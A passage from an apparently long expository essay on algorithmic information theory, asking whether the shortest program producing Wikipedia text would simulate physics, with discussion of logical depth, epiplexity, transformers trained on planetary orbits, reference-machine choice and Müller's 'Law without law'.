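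Christiano objected that a giant universe could run every possible computation, and the automaton could then pick out whichever one gave the right data. Kosoy replied that a random automaton would be very unlikely to make that choice. She estimated that an automaton needs about n particular states to do what an n-bit program does, and that a random table with m states contains them with a probability of about m⁻ⁿ. For n = 100 and m = 1,000,000, this is about 2⁻²⁰⁰⁰, compared with 2⁻¹⁰⁰ for putting the 100 bits in the slow part.

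The reply seems to answer Christiano, but it also counts against the proposal. By the same estimate, a rule that needs few particular states is far more probable than one that needs many, so agents who make their signal easy to read may keep their advantage. The index is also a problem, because an automaton has to count to start reading at a given position, and counting to N takes about N states. A 500-bit index would need around 2⁵⁰⁰ states, so the slow part would have to locate the disk and leave only the decoding to the automaton.

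Kosoy's prior doesn't penalize slow physics, so it changes the relative weights of the physics program and text-level programs much less than Levin's measure does. She noted that it differs from an ordinary simplicity prior by only a constant factor, though the agents' advantage is also only a constant factor.

### Is human text deep?

The physicist Charles Bennett used running time to define a property of text called logical depth. Roughly, a string's depth is the running time of the fastest program that outputs it and is within some chosen number of bits of the shortest such program. A string is deep if it has a short program but every program nearly as short takes a very long time to run.

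A string of a billion zeros is shallow, because a short program prints it quickly. A billion coin tosses are shallow too, because no program is much shorter than one that stores them. Bennett's example of something deeper is an almanac of the positions of the Moon and planets. It contains little more information than the equations and starting positions used to calculate it, but it saves its owner the calculation.

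Bennett took depth as a sign of a long causal history. He proved that a fast process is very unlikely to turn a shallow string into a deep one, so a deep string is good evidence of a long computation. But a long history doesn't always produce depth. A gas sealed in a box for a billion years has a long history, but the positions of its molecules look random, and no description of them is much shorter than a direct list. So the billions of years behind human writing don't show that it is deep.

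Individual facts that took a lot of work to discover don't make a text deep either. Jonathan Schaeffer's team needed about 10¹⁴ calculations to prove in 2007 that checkers is a draw if both sides play perfectly, but an encyclopedia can report the result in a sentence, and a program can store it in a bit or two. A text is deep only if some slow program that outputs it is many bits shorter than any fast one.

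Whether enwik9 is deep therefore depends on the same comparison as before. If the universe had a simple beginning and no chance events, enwik9 would be extremely deep, as far as anyone knows. The physics program would be 26,100 bits long and run for an enormous number of steps, while the best fast program is 843 million bits long. If chance events matter, suppose the physics program is 800 million bits long, most of them noise bits. The text is then shallow if the definition allows programs 50 million bits longer than the shortest, because tufazip qualifies, but it may still be deep if the definition allows only a million extra bits.

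I suspect names, dates and word choices make most of enwik9 more like the gas than the almanac. The regularities in how people behave are the best candidates for depth, because evolution took a very long time to produce them. If a fast program can encode these regularities in about as many bits as a slow program uses to derive them, the text is shallow and an intermediate program is about as short as the physics program.

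### What an observer with little time can learn

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, define epiplexity as the amount of structure that an observer can find in data within a time limit. They consider all programs that can assign probabilities to the data in at most T steps, and choose the one that gives the shortest two-part code on average. The length of this program is the data's epiplexity. The expected length of the rest of the code, which they call time-bounded entropy, measures how much still looks random to that observer.

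Both numbers can change completely with the time limit. Suppose a pseudorandom generator turns a 200-bit seed into a billion bits. An observer with unlimited time needs only the generator and the seed to describe the output. Finzi and colleagues prove that if the generator is cryptographically secure, an observer whose time grows only as a power of the input size can do little better than storing all billion bits. For this observer, the data has almost maximal entropy and almost no structure.

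So even if Schmidhuber is right that a pseudorandom generator determines quantum events, any predictor with a realistic time limit still has to treat them as random, provided the generator is good enough.

Finzi and colleagues also trained language-model-style networks on cellular automata, in which each cell in a row updates based on its own state and its two neighbors' states. Given a random row of 64 cells, the networks were trained to predict the row 48 steps later. All three rules below take 8 bits to write down, and an observer with enough time could simply run them.

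| Rule | What the network learned | Apparent randomness | Structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | nearly everything, very quickly | low | low |
| 30 | almost nothing | high | low |
| 54 | more and more as training continued | medium | high |

The network trained on rule 54 ended up with more structure than the rule contains. Finzi and colleagues make a similar point about the Game of Life. An observer with unlimited time can run the rules, but one with less time does better to learn which shapes occur, how they move and what happens when they collide. A catalog of shapes takes many more bits than the rules but is much faster to use.

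An intermediate program likewise contains facts about people, towns and elections that physics might imply, because deriving them would take too long. According to Finzi and colleagues, an observer with more time can usually find more structure. With unlimited time, though, an observer could reduce a deterministic world to its laws again. The best program for text may therefore grow longer as the time limit rises, and become short only at limits far beyond what any computer could reach.

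Time limits also make the order of a text matter. If an article gives two large prime numbers and then their product, a fast program can calculate the product. If the product comes first, an ideal predictor can still work out the factors, but no known fast method on an ordinary computer can, so a fast program has to store most of their digits. Finzi and colleagues found a milder effect in chess. Networks trained with the final position before the moves had higher losses than networks trained with the moves first, but they also learned more structure.

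### Networks trained on random programs

In *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues tried to bring trained networks closer to the ideal predictor. They generated random programs in a language with seven instructions, ran them, and trained networks to predict the output one symbol at a time. In theory, a network that learned this task perfectly would approach Solomonoff's mixture as the limits on the programs' length and running time were raised.

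In practice each program ran for at most 1,000 steps, used 200 memory cells and printed up to 256 symbols. Larger networks predicted better, and some of what they learned carried over to other kinds of sequence, though the transformers did badly on sequences longer than those in training. Grau-Moya and colleagues say they can't guarantee that their networks match the universality of Solomonoff's mixture. For human text the step limit is the more obvious obstacle, because no program in the training data could have computed anything like a universe in 1,000 steps. That is about 10 doublings from a single step, compared with 400 for Lloyd's estimate.

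### Transformers trained on planetary orbits

Planetary orbits offer a more direct test of whether a model that learns to predict also learns physics, because the correct law is known. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems, or 20 billion tokens. Each sequence listed the positions of up to ten planets and their star at regular intervals, with each coordinate rounded to one of 7,000 values. The network predicted the planets' positions in new systems with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect.

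The researchers then tested whether the network used Newtonian mechanics to do this. They continued its training on a small number of examples in which the correct output was the gravitational force on a planet. A network that already worked with forces should have learned this easily, but this network's predictions for our solar system were poor. They repeated the test on thousands of other systems and used a program to search for a formula that matched the network's answers. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The search gave a different formula for each of five samples, and none was Newton's. One was the cosine of the cosine of a multiple of one mass. A simple method given the true masses, positions and velocities led to Newton's law every time.

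A related experiment with the board game Othello suggests that such networks instead learn to keep enough of the state to predict the next token. Networks that had learned to predict legal moves often reconstructed the board incorrectly, but the incorrect board allowed the same next moves as the real one.

A program can predict these orbits well without representing forces. Vafa and colleagues left out the pull of the planets on each other, so every orbit is an ellipse. A program that stores the ellipse and calculates where the planet is on it makes the same predictions as one that applies Newton's law step by step, and both programs are short. A light planet's mass also has almost no effect on its own orbit, so even an ideal predictor of positions could ignore it. Vafa and colleagues partly addressed this by giving the network two force values from each test orbit, which is enough to determine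 the masses' contribution. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and it did no better.

Two studies from 2026 reached different results. In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue that the extra training in the first study destroyed the knowledge it was meant to reveal. They repeated the experiment but left the trained network unchanged and estimated the force using only a weighted sum of the network's internal activations. On 50 test sets with conditions outside the training range, this estimate had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force, compared with 0.05 after full retraining. The same kind of weighted sum applied directly to the input positions reached only 0.45, so some of the accuracy came from the network's own computation.

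Internò and colleagues blame the examples used for retraining, in which every star had the same mass. The network could reduce its errors on these without keeping track of speed and distance. But their evidence for Newton's law is only approximate. The estimated forces were off by about 25 percent on average, and the formula they recovered was an inverse-square term plus a leftover term. Reading a quantity from a network also doesn't prove that the network uses it to predict.

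In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) changed the network instead of the test. They used a simpler dataset with one planet per star, gave the network exact coordinates instead of rounded ones, and added noise during training to keep small errors from building up. Then they varied how many past positions the network could see.

| Positions the network could see | How well forces could be read from it (R²) | How well the ellipse could be read from it (R²) |
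|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

Two positions show where the planet is and how fast it is moving, which is enough to apply Newton's law but not to fit an ellipse reliably. The network given two positions represented the forces almost perfectly. The network given a hundred fitted an ellipse and continued along it, as Kepler might have done, and it predicted more accurately because errors in individual positions partly cancel when there are many of them.

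The disagreement continues. *From Observation to Insight* (2026), published a few months after both studies, describes networks trained on orbits as failing to learn Newtonian mechanics. It adds that we learn about a network by examining its internals, and that the network may differ from the world it predicts.

None of these networks could do everything an ideal predictor might, because their running time is limited. A transformer with 109 million weights performs only roughly 200 million operations for each token. If it fails to find a law, the reason may be its time limit, its training method or the way it represents numbers, and none of these affects which program is shortest. If it succeeds, it has found a rule about a few visible objects whose positions make up the data. An intermediate program could contain that rule without any fundamental physics. The connection between physical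 laws and the data is also much less direct in human text than in a list of planetary positions.

People often infer what a system computes from how well it predicts, and the experiments are more informative about that inference. Liu and colleagues' networks learned from the same orbits, but they represented either forces or ellipses depending on how much of the past they could see. Good predictions of human text would be an equally poor guide to whether the ideal predictor, which can see all of the past and has unlimited time, was simulating physics.

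## Whether the answer depends on the machine and on what counts as simulating

All the program lengths so far assume an ordinary reference machine. Switching to another machine changes them by an amount that doesn't grow with the text. But the physics program's fixed overhead is only about 26,100 bits, so the switch could reverse the result. Even people who agreed on a machine and had its shortest program for enwik9 could disagree about whether that program simulates the world.

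### Machines with English or physics built in

Machines E and F are modified versions of an ordinary universal machine U. Both read one extra bit at the start of every program. If the bit is 0, they run the rest of the program as U would. If it is 1, E first loads a built-in library of English grammar, vocabulary and stock phrases, while F first loads built-in code that computes a universe from field theory. Both are universal, and every program for U runs on them with one extra bit, a 0, at the start.

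On F, the physics program needs only the extra bit, the index and the bridge rule, which total 10,101 bits, because it no longer has to include Hutter's 16,000 bits for the laws. On E, a text-level program doesn't have to learn from the text what is already in the library. Suppose this saves it a million bits. That seems modest, since nncp appears to use about 37 million more bits on the first 100 million characters of enwik9 than it would at its later rate, although part of the difference comes from the material. If the physics program saves 0.001 bits per character and the text-level program has no other fixed overhead, the break-even lengths are as follows.

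| Reference machine | Physics program's initial disadvantage (bits) | Break-even length (characters) |
|---|---|---|
| U (ordinary) | 26,100 | 26 million |
| F (field theory built in) | 10,100 | 10 million |
| E (English built in) | 1,026,100 | 1.03 billion |

Enwik9 has a billion characters, so the physics program is shorter than the text-level program on U and F but longer on E. The machine also affects prediction. *Transformers As Approximations of Solomonoff Induction* (2024) notes that a predictor makes fewer errors on a sequence if its machine allows a shorter description of that sequence.

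On Hutter's figures, a machine like F could shorten the physics program by at most 26,100 bits, even with the index and the bridge rule also built in. To save more, it would have to contain noise bits, which record history rather than physics. A library of English can save more because the language is itself the product of many historical accidents. The table probably overstates E's effect, because the physics program could recover some of this saving on E by using the library to pick out histories in which people speak the right language.

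Ordinary programming languages differ much less than E and F, which nobody would propose as neutral machines. Xu's two codes for the Game of Life, at 6 and 96 bytes, differ by 720 bits, and an interpreter for a small language might take a few thousand bits. In the earlier illustration, an intermediate program was 440,000 bits shorter than the physics program at a billion characters, so a few thousand bits would not change which was shorter. But they could if the two lengths were close, and they always affect the odds. Even 720 bits change the ratio of two programs' weights by a factor of 2⁷²⁰.

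### The search for a natural machine

Excluding machines like E and F requires a definition of a natural machine, and nobody has a satisfactory one. Hutter's *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) ranks finding one as the most important problem on its list and probably the hardest.

Choosing the machine with the shortest description doesn't settle which machine to use, because measuring a description already requires a machine. Starting with any machine and repeatedly switching to the one that the current machine describes most briefly also fails, because the procedure could stop at a machine built so that its own description is the shortest on it, whatever else it has built in.

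A universal prior is also easy to bias. If we give any computable predictor 99.9 percent of the initial weight and divide the remaining 0.1 percent among all programs in the usual way, the result is still a universal mixture, by a lemma in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. The favored predictor could be a physics program or a table of word statistics, and every other program loses only as much weight as if it were about 10 bits longer. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) concludes that if some class of machines is especially suitable for induction, it must exclude arbitrary weightings of this kind. This condition is useful, but it doesn't identify which machines are suitable.

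Sterkenburg points out that the invariance theorem is reassuring only if someone fixes the machines before seeing the text. Enwik9 already exists, so anyone can now pick two machines on which its complexity differs by as much as they like.

### A human brain as the reference machine

In one thought experiment, the reference machine is a person in an empty room with an endless notebook. The program is a set of instructions in English, and the output is whatever the person writes down. If the person never dies, tires or makes a mistake, this machine is universal, because the instructions can include a Python program and a request to work through it by hand.

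On this machine, "the woman at the end of the street is a witch, and she did it" is a very short hypothesis about almost anything, but the usual reply is that it predicts very little. The instructions would still have to describe what the witch did in enough detail to produce the data. For an ordinary video of a walk through a building, a hypothesis without magic would need far fewer additional bits.

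This deals with the witch, but Wikipedia is a harder case. A well-read person needs only a short instruction to write a passable article about Vienna, so with the brain as the machine, an intermediate program could leave out much of the information about people and places. If the person were a physicist, stating the laws of physics would also take only a line or two, but by Hutter's estimate that would save at most 16,000 bits.

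The invariance theorem is little help here because the translation is much longer in one direction than in the other. Instructions for running U by hand would fit on a few pages, but a translation in the other direction has to contain the whole brain, which takes roughly 100 trillion bits.

The best objection to the brain machine is that a brain already contains what somebody has learned from the world, including from books, so a prior defined by it already includes that evidence. The same objection applies, much more weakly, to Python, whose designers chose operations that people find useful. Some people defend Python-like machines because the laws of our universe seem short in such languages, but we learned that by observation, and evidence is supposed to change the weights of hypotheses rather than guide the choice of prior.

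### Neth's dilemma

The two best-known problems with Solomonoff's prior are that it depends on the choice of machine and that nobody can compute it. Defenders usually answer the first by saying that priors based on different machines almost surely converge on the same predictions as data accumulates, and the second by saying that computers can approximate the prior, for example by limiting how long each program may run. The philosopher Sven Neth argues that they can't rely on both replies.

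1. By Putnam's argument, every computable predictor gives probability zero to some endless computable sequence.
2. Two approximations may give probability zero to different sequences.
3. The proof of convergence requires the two priors to agree on which events have probability zero.
4. So two approximations may never converge, and more data can even drive them further apart.

The guarantee that data will eventually cancel the effect of the machine therefore requires a prior that no one can use, and it doesn't hold for approximations.

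A defender might say that an approximation only estimates one's real probabilities, which are uncomputable, but Neth doubts that a physical agent could have such probabilities. Uncomputability doesn't stop us from asking about enwik9's shortest program, but convergence doesn't help us answer, because it concerns endless data and enwik9 is finite. Sterkenburg notes that even with endless data, any two of these priors have sequences on which their predictions never converge. The dilemma is more serious for anyone who hopes to learn about the ideal predictor from trained networks, which at best approximate it.

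### Whether the prior supports Occam's razor

Sterkenburg also questions the link between Solomonoff's prior and Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler explanations. Short programs have more weight because the machine reads fair coin flips. If the coin landed on 0 nine times in ten, the probability would be about 0.35 for a program of ten zeros and one in ten billion for a program of ten ones, although they are equally long. Yet across all suitable machines, the biased coin produces exactly the same class of priors as the fair one. Describing these priors as favoring short programs is therefore optional.

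One reply is that every prior over all programs must eventually favor short ones. At most ten programs can have a probability of 1/10 or more, and at most a million can have a probability of one in a million or more, so all sufficiently long programs must have tiny probabilities. This is correct but very weak, because it allows a prior that puts nearly all its weight on programs exactly a million bits long.

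Solomonoff defended the prior by arguing that it could serve as a "gold standard" for practical methods. Sterkenburg replies that any computable method counts as an approximation to the standard on some machine, because one can design a universal machine that runs only that method within the chosen limits. The advice to approximate the standard therefore gives little guidance until someone argues for a particular machine, which would be much like arguing for particular assumptions about the data.

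These points weaken the inference from "this program is shortest" to "this is what a good predictor should believe", though they don't change which program is shortest on a given machine. If the shortest program for enwik9 on machine U computes a universe, that is a fact about enwik9 and U, and we would need a separate argument for why U matters.

### Three tests for a simulation

Machine F raises a different problem. On F, a program can start up a universe with a single bit, and it isn't obvious whether the program or the machine is doing the simulating. It seems best to look at the whole computation, wherever its instructions are stored. That still leaves the question of what the computation has to do, and there are at least three possible tests:

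- Step matching: the computation's successive states correspond to successive states of the world.
- Read-out: a short decoder can extract facts about the world from the computation's state.
- Intervention: changing the computation's state changes the text as the corresponding change in the world would have done.

The table shows how they apply to a physics program, an intermediate program and a lookup table, which here means a program that stores the whole text and prints it.

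| Test | Physics program | Intermediate program | Lookup table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step matching | passes | passes for people, places and events | fails, unless the mapping does the work |
| Read-out | passes for fields; facts about people need a long decoder | passes for whatever it represents | passes only for facts in the text, with a decoder that can read English |
| Intervention | passes, if the index can still find the text | passes for whatever it represents | fails |

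Step matching is a useless test of simulation unless the mapping is limited. For example, a table can pair each number on a counter that runs from 1 to 1,000 with the state of a 10,000-cell Game of Life grid at that step. Under this mapping the counter goes through exactly the right states, but the table contains the grid's entire history, which takes 10 million bits, and the counter supplies only a row number. The same method could pair the steps of a lookup table, or the ticks of a clock, with successive states of the universe.

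The mapping has to be both short and fast compared with the computation it interprets. If it only had to be short, it could take the number n and run the Game of Life for n steps, and the mapping itself would be doing the simulating. The read-out test needs the same restriction. Given unlimited time, a short decoder could take the stored text, compute possible universes until it found one containing that text, and then output the weather on a day that no article mentions.

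The physics program does badly on the read-out test. It contains far more information about France in 1900 than any encyclopedia, but extracting the country's population requires a rule for recognizing people and borders in a pattern of field values. An intermediate program may have a table entry for that number. Reading a fact from a system also doesn't show that the system uses it, which was a weakness of the experiments that estimated gravitational force from a network's activations.

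The intervention test addresses this. If someone changes a town's founding date from 1887 to 1890 in an intermediate program, the article on the town changes, and so does the article on the railway that mentions the date. If someone makes the same change in one place in a lookup table, the railway article stays the same. An online learner is in between. If it reads the altered date in the first article, it will raise the probability of that date in the second, but it won't adjust the mayor's age to make him three years older when the town was founded.

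The physics program should do best on this test, because the simulated world would respond to a change in ways no programmer had to anticipate. But almost any earlier change would leave the disk somewhere other than where the index points, so the program would print garbage even though the simulation had responded correctly. A program that searched for the text could still work after the change, so the test is fair only if it examines the simulated disk separately from the rule for locating it.

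The intervention test comes closest to what people usually mean by a simulation, because it requires the represented world to produce the text. An intermediate program passes this test. The towns, rivers and bodies it represents are physical objects, so a person could reasonably say that it simulates the physical world in very low detail. Someone who thinks a simulation must include quantum fields would disagree, partly over what "simulate" means. The claim that the shortest program computes the laws of physics is much more specific, and it would be false if the shortest program were an intermediate one.

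### Programs with the same output

All three tests depend on a program's internal workings, while Solomonoff's prior depends only on its length and output. This difference underlies the forum debate *Solomonoff's solipsism*. The original poster argued that Solomonoff induction gives zero probability to anything but solipsism, because every hypothesis is just a one-dimensional sequence of states.

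Commenters replied that this confuses a model with the sequence it predicts. A model can contain laws, 13.7 billion years of history and an observer with a particular set of sensors, although it outputs only the signal from the sensors. It can describe an eternal universe and still predict that the data will soon stop because the camera is about to fail. The poster answered that the commenters had added this larger reality, which appears nowhere in the definition of Solomonoff induction. One commenter conceded that a simpler model with no outside world might make the same predictions, but suspected that a universe plus a "you are here" marker would be close to the shortest model.

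The commenters are right that the prior includes models of a larger world, but this shows little, because the prior gives some weight to every program that fits the data, even a lookup table. The poster is right that nothing in the definition favors a program for containing a world. Whether programs that contain one dominate depends on their lengths, as with enwik9. The commenter's suspicion is a version of the few-kilobyte argument.

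There may also be several programs of almost the same length that work quite differently. If the shortest program computed a universe and an intermediate program were 5 bits longer, the intermediate program would have 1/32 of the shortest program's weight, and a slightly different machine could make the intermediate program the shortest instead.

A program can also include a simulation that has no effect on its output. On F, it could start the built-in universe, ignore it, and print the text by ordinary compression, using only a few more bits than the compression alone. This program would pass the step-matching test because it computes a universe, but it would fail the intervention test because changing that universe would not change the text.

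### Dividing a program into structure and noise

Separating the structure in the text from the noise might settle what a program represents. If the laws of physics were part of the structure, they would be part of what the text is about in some objective sense. The standard attempt uses all two-part codes that are at most a fixed number of bits, say 100, longer than the shortest program. The text's sophistication is the length of the smallest model among these codes.

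Bloem, de Rooij and Adriaans show in *The problem of Sophistication* that this division depends heavily on the machine, even though Kolmogorov complexity changes only by a constant. They describe three ways the division can fail.

1. A machine may refer to models inefficiently, for instance by a string of zeros whose length grows exponentially with the model's number. A model that normally takes 400 bits would then need more storage than the observable universe has. The shortest programs avoid this by first calling a more efficient universal machine.
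2. The model may be a universal machine. It has a fixed size, and everything specific to the text counts as noise.
3. On some machines, every model has a penalty except the one that contains the entire text, so everything counts as structure.

Researchers usually try to prevent the second problem by requiring models that always halt. Bloem and colleagues get around this requirement with a universal machine that stops each program after a number of steps given by the Ackermann function. The function grows so fast that the limit affects hardly any ordinary program, and even a simulation of a quantum universe would finish in time. With this machine as the model, both Hutter's 16,000 bits of physical law and the spelling of "dog" would count as noise.

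Small changes in the slack can be just as disruptive. *Sophistication vs Logical Depth* (2013) explains that most versions of sophistication are unstable when the slack grows by an amount proportional to the logarithm of the text's length. For enwik9, that logarithm is only 33. Finzi and colleagues add that strings with high sophistication exist, but nobody can identify a particular one. *Two problems for sophistication* (2015) suggests that an objective measure may be impossible.

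The machines that cause the worst results are contrived, and an ordinary one may have a sensible division. But the problem of the universal model also arises on ordinary machines. An interpreter might take a few thousand bits on U, so it would be an acceptable model once the slack was that large. The intervention test avoids this problem because it needs only a running program and doesn't depend on which bits someone labels as structure.

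### Müller's argument in reverse

The argument for the physics program assumes a physical world and concerns the length of the shortest program that describes something in it. Müller (2019), in *Law without law*, instead tries to derive the appearance of an external world from algorithmic probability, without assuming that one exists.

Müller represents everything in an observer's mind or memory at a given moment, conscious or not, as a finite string of bits. The observer then moves to a longer string, and the universal prior gives the chance of each next bit. Müller means a real chance, not a belief, so an insect walking toward the edge of a table has a high chance of falling next even if it has no beliefs about falling.

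To avoid dependence on the machine, a statement counts in the theory only if it holds for the prior of every universal machine. This also removes dependence on the encoding. For example, exchanging all zeros and ones changes the individual priors but not the set of priors.

Regularities persist under these assumptions. Suppose a string has passed a computable test at every step so far, and some continuation always passes the next step. A program can then produce an endless string that always passes, so the prior gives that string at least some positive probability c. The chances of failing at each next step, given no failure so far, therefore add up to at most ln(1/c) over all future steps, so they must shrink toward zero. The same theorem covers a test that reverses its meaning after a trillion steps, but that test takes more bits to describe, so its bound is weaker and the simpler regularity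 stabilizes sooner.

A second theorem covers probabilistic laws. Let μ be any computable probability law, and let K(μ) be the length in bits of its shortest description. With probability at least 2^−K(μ), the observer's chances converge to those given by μ. If one law's shortest description is 10 bits shorter than another's, its minimum probability is about a thousand times higher.

Müller then considers the shortest program for μ. It starts in a simple state, reads random bits, carries out a possibly enormous computation and occasionally outputs the observer's next bit. Modeling this computation would help the observer predict that bit, and the observer might call it the external world. This world would have simple laws, chance events and something like a beginning. Müller also needs a "locator function" that reads the observer's state out of the process, which is the same thing as the index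 and bridge rule.

In *Realism about the external world*, McQueen and Müller (2026) present an updated version of the theory as a debate between McQueen, who believes in a fundamental physical world, and Müller, who doesn't. The theory makes strong assumptions. It assumes that an observer's state is discrete and complete, so that no further fact about where the observer is located has any effect. In its present mathematical form it also assumes that observers never forget anything, which McQueen and Müller acknowledge is only approximately true. Müller's earlier paper also assumes that the chances converge to a computable law, while acknowledging that they might not.

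The theorems describe the long run for an observer whose state records everything that observer has experienced. Enwik9 is finite and records much less, so the theorems don't determine what its shortest program does. The poster's objection in the solipsism debate also applies to the step from μ to an external world, since many programs can compute the same probabilities. Müller chooses the shortest one and calls its computation the world, which makes it almost true by definition that the shortest program computes the world, whatever that world contains. If the shortest program for an observer's experiences represented people and towns but no fields, people and towns would be the basic contents of that observer's world in this theory.
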